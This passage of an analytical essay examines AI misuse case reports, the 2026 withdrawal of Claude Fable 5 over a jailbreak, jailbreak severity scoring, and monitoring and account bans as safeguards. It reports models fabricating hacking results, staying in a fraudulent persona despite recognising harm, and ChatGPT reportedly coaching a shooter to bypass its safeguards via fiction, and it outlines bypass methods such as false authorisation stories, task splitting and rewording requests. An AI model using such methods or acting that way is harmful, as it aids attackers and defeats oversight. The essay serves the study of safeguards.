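That estimate doesn't cover the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did this part and that it was the hardest. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

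Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help other defenders spot the group, and that the group's techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack, but noted that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had really sped up. These criticisms are fair, but they cast more doubt on how much Claude helped than on whether the attack happened. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the campaign, but its entry follows Anthropic's account and so isn't independent confirmation.

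A criminal had used a similar cover story a few months earlier in a data-extortion scheme involving Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. In a file of standing instructions for Claude, the criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester. Claude helped to break into networks, decided which data to steal, studied the victims' finances to set a ransom and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid ransoms ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of attack. It did not report whether anyone had paid.

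Google's threat intelligence group described a similar trick in November 2025. Google's Gemini model refused a hacker's request, then helped after the hacker said it was for a hacking competition.

Cover stories work because security testers do much the same things as criminals, but with permission. A model that reads only the conversation can't check whether the permission is real.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they didn't. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

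Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider. In another theft, they used AI agents to do nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company.

Anthropic explains in detail what Claude did in these operations, but not how the hackers got around its refusal training. They may have used jailbreaks or requests that looked like ordinary programming.

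### Work that looks ordinary

Some misuse doesn't require tricking the model. In 2025 Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, in order to raise money for their country's weapons programmes. At least 87% of the activity that Anthropic categorised was ordinary programming. The operatives lied to their employers about who they were, but they could ask Claude for the same help as any other programmer.

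A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on a network of dating apps, and over two weeks in April 2026 they chatted with at least 25,000 users. The apps claimed that everyone on them was human and charged users to keep talking. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few conversations, including some with people who were seriously ill or in distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, so its refusal training failed without a jailbreak.

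Many operations got refusals for some requests and help with others. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several:

| Operation | What Claude refused | What the users still got |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware and phishing | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Much of the same work, split into small programming jobs |
| Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda | Surveillance tools, including a browser extension that collected users' identities |
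| Chinese local security services | A weekly report on people who might cause unrest | After further prompting, advice naming ten private citizens to control |
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Scripts, staff contracts and posts |
| Rocket developers in northern Yemen | Many requests, though Anthropic gives no figure | Guidance software, with its purpose hidden and the work split across sessions |

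A Yemeni group used several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that it could use without Claude.

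Whether these are jailbreaks depends on how broadly the word is defined. Rephrasing a request until the model complies clearly counts, but getting help with a surveillance tool that the safeguards were not meant to block does not. Splitting a job into harmless pieces is a borderline case, since no single request defeats a safeguard but the whole series does. Jailbreaks were involved in most of the serious hacking and weapons cases in which Anthropic explains how the safeguards failed if splitting counts, and in a much smaller share if it doesn't.

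Training a model to resist false stories won't help it catch a harmless-looking piece of code. Catching that requires monitoring across sessions and accounts.

### Harms that no safeguard stopped

In early January 2026, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes. They did not need a jailbreak. Grok made the images when asked and posted them publicly, including some that showed children.

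Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several other countries opened investigations. Grok's developer, xAI, first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing.

This case supports the claim that misuse is already causing serious harm, but it is poor evidence that safeguards can't work, because the developer could have blocked the whole category from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor think a block like that is reasonable for nude images.

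Misuse is much harder to distinguish from legitimate research in biology. Anthropic's 2026 report describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins or to build a collection of venom molecules for developing new compounds. Such work can lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because the classifier targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. One researcher told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which substances were involved.

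Anthropic says that the people in its biology cases are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm, so these may not be cases of misuse. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that a classifier can't tell good purposes from bad in this kind of research, and concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities.

### Moving to another model

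Even a safeguard that works may only send people to another company's model. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a service that resold access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. The service's developers had built in a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

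However, people who switch to a weaker model can get much less help. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's more capable models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, far less than the more capable ones could have. This is some of the best evidence that an imperfect safeguard can reduce the help people actually get, though it comes from the company that built the safeguard.

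Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also looked for models with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, so Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

Attackers can also use other people's accounts. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month using Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, with access through stolen API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to the model. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and published a tool for searching by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic's records listed the activity under the owners of the keys, so a check on the customer's identity would have approved the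 wrong person.

Misuse of open-weight models leaves even less evidence. Google's threat intelligence group reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had targeted Ukraine with malware that used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write its commands. The malware accessed the model through a hosting service, which left some trace that running the model on the hackers' own computers would not have.

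Criminals can also combine models. One consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant designed it to bypass Malian laws that require a court order for some records, and it can produce a report on any phone number without a warrant. The finished system runs a language model on its own machines, so Anthropic's ban stopped further development but not the surveillance.

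OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes offenders adding AI to their existing ways of working and increasingly using several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. A refusal from one model may therefore block only part of an operation, and sometimes a part that is easy to replace.

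Jailbreaking is an important way to get help with hacking, but there is little evidence that it is the main route to misuse in general. People can get help with fraud, propaganda and much surveillance work using only requests that look normal.

### Bombings and shootings

On New Year's Day 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. These accounts suggest that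 ChatGPT answered fairly ordinary questions, with no sign of a jailbreak.

In May 2025 a man blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the building. Records from an AI chat app show that he had researched how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors alleged that another man had sent him about 180 pounds of the chemical and later paid for 90 more. The two had also run experiments together in a garage.

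OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that investigators could not conclusively establish that the bomb contained ammonium nitrate, so it isn't clear that the bomber used what he learned from the AI app. He also had a human accomplice and a large supply of chemicals. The public account doesn't establish whether the app refused any of his requests.

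Courts are now considering what ChatGPT contributed to two shootings, including the April 2025 attack at Florida State University. A survivor of that attack is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan it (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In its defence to a suit over the same attack, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

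The other shooting is the closest known case to a mass-casualty attack linked to a jailbreak. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, notes that the shooter kept using ChatGPT through other accounts.

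In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the Tumbler Ridge shooter how to get round its safeguards by presenting questions about violence as fiction. It also reported that the chatbot had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom. If this is right, the shooter jailbroke ChatGPT by following its advice. But Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article did not describe its sources.

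Better evidence may come soon. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (December 5, 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the conversations released to the public, in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia.

A jailbroken model may have contributed to one mass shooting, but nobody has publicly established that the attack depended on it. Even if the conversations with the model confirmed the jailbreak, they might not settle that question, because people have long carried out shootings without AI. Nobody has publicly traced a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to a jailbroken model.

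Monitoring came closer than any other safeguard to preventing the Tumbler Ridge attack, and it worked months in advance. The response failed. The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not contact the police, who might have been able to intervene, until after the attack.

### What case reports leave out

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical. This kind of selection probably exaggerates the role of jailbreaks, because an elaborate evasion is more notable than a fraudster's request for a polite email. Companies also have their own interests. In the same report, for example, Anthropic accuses several of its Chinese competitors of copying Claude.

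Outside evidence supports some of the cases. Microsoft had already described the method the Russian spies used to attack people through hotel Wi-Fi, and an investigative group alerted Anthropic to the propaganda in the Central African Republic. For many other cases, only the developer has the conversations.

Records of misuse leave out whatever went undetected, and some kinds of misuse are much easier to miss than others. Anthropic found users hiding behind resellers, stolen keys and services for which it keeps no record of the content. It reported no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. This could mean the safeguards worked, or that the people who got past them also avoided detection.

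A case report also has no control group, unlike an uplift trial, so no one knows what the offender would have done without AI. Anthropic's 2026 report suggests that AI mostly saved hackers labour. None of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, but individuals handled dozens of victims at once and some break-ins took only two or three hours. Saving labour can still cause a lot of harm, because it can let a criminal attack many more companies with existing methods.

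The amount of AI-generated material is a poor measure of harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real readers.

The total number of attempts is also unknown. Thirty published cases would imply about 33 serious operations in all if a company catches nine in ten, or 3,000 if it catches one in a hundred. A rise in published cases could therefore mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

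Anthropic came closer to a proper count in biology, where it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

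## The 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 because researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Officials treated one bypass as reason enough to take a model off the market, so the case is useful for judging step 2 of the argument, that a safeguard attackers can bypass cannot reliably prevent harm.

### Three days on the market

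Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. Its own staff, outside firms and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

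Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards to make it point out flaws in software. AInauten's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which summarises reporting by Axios, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other company contacts reached officials on Thursday night and Friday. Anthropic got 90 minutes' warning. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

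The order was an export control, which limits which foreigners may receive a sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it lifted the controls on June 30 after a Commerce Department review. Fable became available again on July 1, after 18 days, with a new classifier.

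### What the researchers got Fable to do

The most detailed public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic asked her to review the report, and she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

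Moussouris sees this as ordinary defensive work, since a programmer has to find a flaw to fix it and needs a test to confirm the fix. She argues that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing software. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

The test scripts are harder to dismiss than the repairs. One way to check a repair is to attack the software and see whether the attack fails, and the same script might succeed against an unrepaired copy. Anthropic may have been referring to such a script when it later said that Fable had, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In its first statement, the company had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws.

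### Reckless company or hasty government

The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that, according to a senior official, the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If that is accurate, officials might have accepted something short of a withdrawal.

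Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives a different account of the same day. It says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence, although Anthropic had seen a report it believed was behind the order. The company called the bypass narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases by all leading developers.

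Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could find the same flaws as Fable. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the order didn't deprive attackers of any capability in Amazon's report, because they could have used Kimi, a Chinese model that American export controls don't reach.

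However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it compared the models only on the flaws in Amazon's report. It did not report trying the technique on flaws that only Fable could find. The technique might also have worked on those harder flaws, which would have been a much more serious failure.

The warning about halting releases is plausible because AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by late 2025. A rule against any known bypass would have removed all those systems from the market. But the government may have meant to apply a stricter rule only to models with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled experts, and Fable is the same model with more safeguards.

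More than a hundred security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The security expert Alex Stamos organised the group, according to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders wanted the model than of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

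Moussouris also had in mind a precedent from 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws and respond to attacks. She was part of the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

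Hacking is a difficult subject for a classifier because attackers and defenders need much of the same help. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
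| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from some mistakes |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the third row and some mistaken blocking in the fourth a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass reaches only harmless material.

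Suppose a classifier scores requests for risk from 0 to 100, and the dangerous ones score 70 or more. If the developer blocks everything from 70 up, a trick that lowers a request's score by 10 points will let some dangerous requests through. If the developer blocks everything from 40 up instead, the same trick lets through only requests that would otherwise score 40 to 49, and an attacker must lower the score by more than 30 points to get anything dangerous. However, the lower threshold also stops honest users from getting help with requests that score 40 to 69.

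Anthropic made the margin for Fable much larger than for any earlier model, and users noticed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged Fable's filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model, citing its handling of the question "What is protein?" Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when its author used Fable to look for research on jailbreaks, the classifier passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later redrew the boundary for biology, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the classifier now blocks far fewer harmless questions.

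The margin also explains part of the argument over whether Amazon's researchers had jailbroken Fable at all. The answer depends on whether the safeguards were meant to block everything inside the margin or only dangerous help. Moussouris told The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended". Anthropic called the bypass a minor jailbreak, one that gets into the margin but no further.

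A wide margin therefore blocks more requests that are harmless, and when researchers get around one of these blocks, the press can report it as a jailbreak. If Anthropic had never tried to stop Fable from reviewing code for flaws, Amazon's researchers could have asked for a review without bypassing anything.

### A new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Moussouris's prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour therefore looks too pessimistic, but Moussouris was right that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reports that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how much more often.

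The classifier's benefit is less clear. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers Fable's users instead, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. So blocking the technique does little to keep an attacker from getting the results in Amazon's report. Blocking it would matter more if the technique also worked on flaws too difficult for Opus 4.8.

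According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led to the ban.

### Does one bypass mean failure?

*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) describes Fable as the supposedly safe version of a powerful hacking model and says its restriction "was bypassed within days". That is true, but it does not show how much of the restriction the bypass removed.

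Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks from two worse kinds: narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them. By this classification, Fable's safeguards had a gap but still blocked most help with dangerous tasks. No one had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable to Anthropic by June 30. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found none in July with its 1,500 ready-made attacks.

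If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard but got nothing they couldn't have got from weaker models. That would disprove the rule that any jailbreak means the safeguards have failed, though one case can't show how often jailbreaks are this harmless. The lack of reported attacks using the technique isn't reassuring either, because few people knew about it and Fable had been available for only three days.

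Anthropic's argument also works unusually well for hacking, because finding a flaw helps the defender who repairs it, and many other tools can find the easy flaws. A narrow jailbreak that reliably supplied one missing step in making a nerve agent would have no such benefit, and it could be very dangerous without being universal.

According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had tried the same requests on Mythos and Opus, but the officials acted before Anthropic had published its comparison with other companies' models. The officials had a report of a bypass in a model that could have been extremely useful to attackers, so a pause while testers checked how far the bypass went would have been defensible. An 18-day withdrawal is harder to defend, because Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could find the same flaws, and testers could probably have checked that claim within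 days.

The withdrawal also hurt security, because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find and repair flaws. Less protected models stayed on the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had not relied on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. It added that the administration's motives were hard to judge because of its bad relationship with Anthropic.

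### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic said that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and published a draft of one. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker over existing tools. The top score is for work at the level of a human expert, or for a large saving of experts' time, where misuse would have severe consequences.
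- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, scores zero.

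The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, unless capability gain is zero, in which case the result is CJS-0. Anthropic would let assessors raise the final level but never lower it. They could raise it, for example, if a narrow technique had revealed a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that programmers had built into a huge number of applications. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because an attacker could have broken into systems that nobody yet knew were vulnerable.

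If someone jailbroke a model today and got the same answer, the finding would be CJS-0, even if the technique were public and worked on the first try. Log4Shell is famous and every scanner detects it, so the attacker would already have the information and the capability gain would be zero.

Under this method, Amazon's finding would probably score CJS-0 or close to it, if Anthropic is right about what other models can do. A score can also fall under this method without anyone fixing anything. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, as AISI estimated in summer 2026, a jailbreak that offers a large capability gain in June could offer almost none by the following January.

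A low score would be misleading if assessors looked only at the examples in a researcher's report. A technique demonstrated on a known flaw such as Log4Shell may also work for finding flaws that nobody knows about. Assessors would have to try it on harder problems before they could say that the gain was zero.

### Who should do the scoring

Software companies already use a similar system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber welcomes Anthropic's draft but warns against repeating the mistakes organisations made with CVSS. They used its scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The newsletter cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

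It finds a similar gap in Anthropic's four criteria, which leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique could get the same severity score whether it makes a customer-service chatbot embarrass its owner or makes an agent with control of a company's servers shut them down.

Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because a company that grades jailbreaks of its own products has a reason to give low scores. Its first criterion, whether weaker models could have done the same, is sensible, but its defence in June depended on the same question. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent group such as OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance and is already developing a scoring system for flaws in AI.

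Outside pressure seems to affect how companies handle jailbreak reports. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for any security researcher to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable, though it didn't pay for reports. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is much more restricted. Gleave attributes the difference to the pressure after the suspension, since the severity of the risks doesn't seem to explain it.

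In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system, modeled on CVSS. It grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria resemble Anthropic's first three, but the system has no separate criterion for discoverability. Leaving that out would make scores more stable, but a secret technique would keep the same score after someone posted it online, even though far more people could then use it.

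The other difference is who backs the proposal. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their agreement would carry more weight than one company's draft and would bind both the company that reported the Fable jailbreak and the company that had to deal with it. But the companies would still be assessing their own products. The developers of Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi, whose models did badly in FAR.AI's tests, are not members.

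### A licence in all but name

A severity score would have settled the dispute in June only if the government had agreed in advance to act on it. Ten days before the withdrawal, the president had signed an executive order on advanced AI, which led to a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most powerful models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The day after Fable returned, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) described American policy as essentially a licensing regime.

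Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Four months after the withdrawal, in an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare called *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the framework's text, the public can't check whether a minor jailbreak would still be enough to take a model off the market.

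## Safeguards that do not depend on the model refusing

An attacker who jailbreaks a model still faces other obstacles. The company has the conversation and can close the account or call the police. A DNA supplier can turn down the attacker's order, and programmers can repair the flaw the attacker hoped to use. Step 2 of the argument, that safeguards cannot reliably prevent harmful use because attackers can bypass them, leaves these out by treating the model's refusal as the last obstacle.

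### Many questions, one mistake

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris made the best-known version of this case in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They assumed that models would stay about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 and asked how a company could still prevent a biological attack. They think a small team of non-experts would need to ask a model hundreds or even thousands of questions, so the company would only have to notice one of them to detect the team.

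Under one proposal, an AI company removes biology from its general model's training data and sells access to a separate biology model, perhaps at five times the price, to customers who have shown a passport. Several AI monitors check exchanges for signs of weapons work or jailbreaking. The monitors are deliberately different, so that a trick that gets past one is less likely to get past the rest. For example, one might receive only the question and another only a reworded copy of the answer. Human biologists then read the most suspicious exchanges. The company permanently bans anyone caught jailbreaking and reports anyone caught working on a weapon to the FBI.

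Suppose the staff can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, and each harmful question from a skilled attacker has a 5% chance of being among them. If the attacker needs to ask 100 such questions, the chance that none is noticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so monitoring would catch about 99.4% of such attackers before they finished.

The chance that at least one attacker succeeds rises with the number of attackers, and would be about 70% if 200 people tried. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest requiring the company to shut down its biology model, or make its monitoring much more reliable, if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models. This rule would work well if attackers arrived gradually, but less well if many started in the same month.

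The plan depends most on how many questions an attacker needs to ask. If attackers needed ten questions instead of 100, about 60% of them would go unnoticed. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that a few very good answers would help much with a biological weapon, but they admit that their argument might depend on this. Active Site's laboratory trial supports them for novices, because its participants ran into new problems over eight weeks. But a trained biologist who is missing one step might need the model's help for only an afternoon.

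They treated hacking differently, expecting AI mainly to make hackers' labour cheaper, because thousands of people already hack for a living. They estimated that a company might only have to hold criminal queries to 100,000 to keep the damage under $100 million, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. That estimate looks dated now. GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a simulated company network without human help for $168, so a single session that the safeguards miss could do far more than $1,000 of damage.

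### How long an attacker lasts

Bans can stop persistent attackers even when each attempt is unlikely to trigger one. Suppose every attempt at misuse carries an independent 2% chance of a ban. The chance of lasting 200 attempts is then 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, and half of all attackers would be banned by their 35th attempt.

An attacker with five accounts can be banned four times and still finish if the company doesn't realise the accounts belong to the same person.

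| Accounts | Chance of completing 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 99% |

Bans do almost nothing to stop someone who can open new accounts freely. The Tumbler Ridge shooter kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after a ban, and the operator behind the chikungunya request was back on Claude within days.

Differences in skill among attackers matter too. If half the attackers face a 3.5% chance of a ban on each attempt and the more careful half face 0.5%, the average is still 2%. But 37% of the careful half would last 200 attempts, so about 18% of all attackers would finish, ten times as many as if everyone faced a 2% chance. A company that measured only the average would badly underestimate its risk.

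A shared jailbreak reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. An attacker working alone may use most of the 200 attempts to find a technique that works, while somebody who reads about one online might need only 20. About 67% of attackers would last that long, so out of 1,000 attackers, about 670 would finish if they all had the shared technique, compared with about 18 if they worked alone. The company can reduce the 670 by training its classifiers on the technique, but that won't stop attackers who have already finished.

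No one knows how likely an attempt at misuse is to end in a ban, because a company can't count the attackers it misses. Published cases, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, show only that monitoring sometimes works.

### Keeping the conversations

If someone splits a weapons project into requests that each look harmless, monitors can recognise it only if the company has stored those requests. Anthropic therefore requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it store their data for 30 days. Its statement on the June withdrawal said that the stored data helps it study jailbreaks and shut them down, but that the policy has "real costs for us with customers". If someone spread a project over three months, the company would still have only about a third of it on file at any time, unless it kept suspicious conversations for longer.

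The obvious objection to storing and reviewing conversations is privacy. A law firm may not be allowed to keep clients' secrets on another company's computers, thieves may steal stored conversations, and governments may want access to them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would remove some personal details before anyone reads an exchange, but they think people should stop expecting their queries to powerful models to be private. They compare these queries to emails sent to a contractor. That seems reasonable for a specialised biology model with a few thousand professional users, but it's much harder to accept for a general assistant that people ask about their illnesses and marriages.

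### Knowing who the customer is

Identity checks, such as requiring a passport, make it harder for one person to open spare accounts. They also mean that someone who misuses the model risks prosecution as well as a ban.

These safeguards can also help a company tell a professional security tester from a criminal who sends the same request. Anthropic notes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

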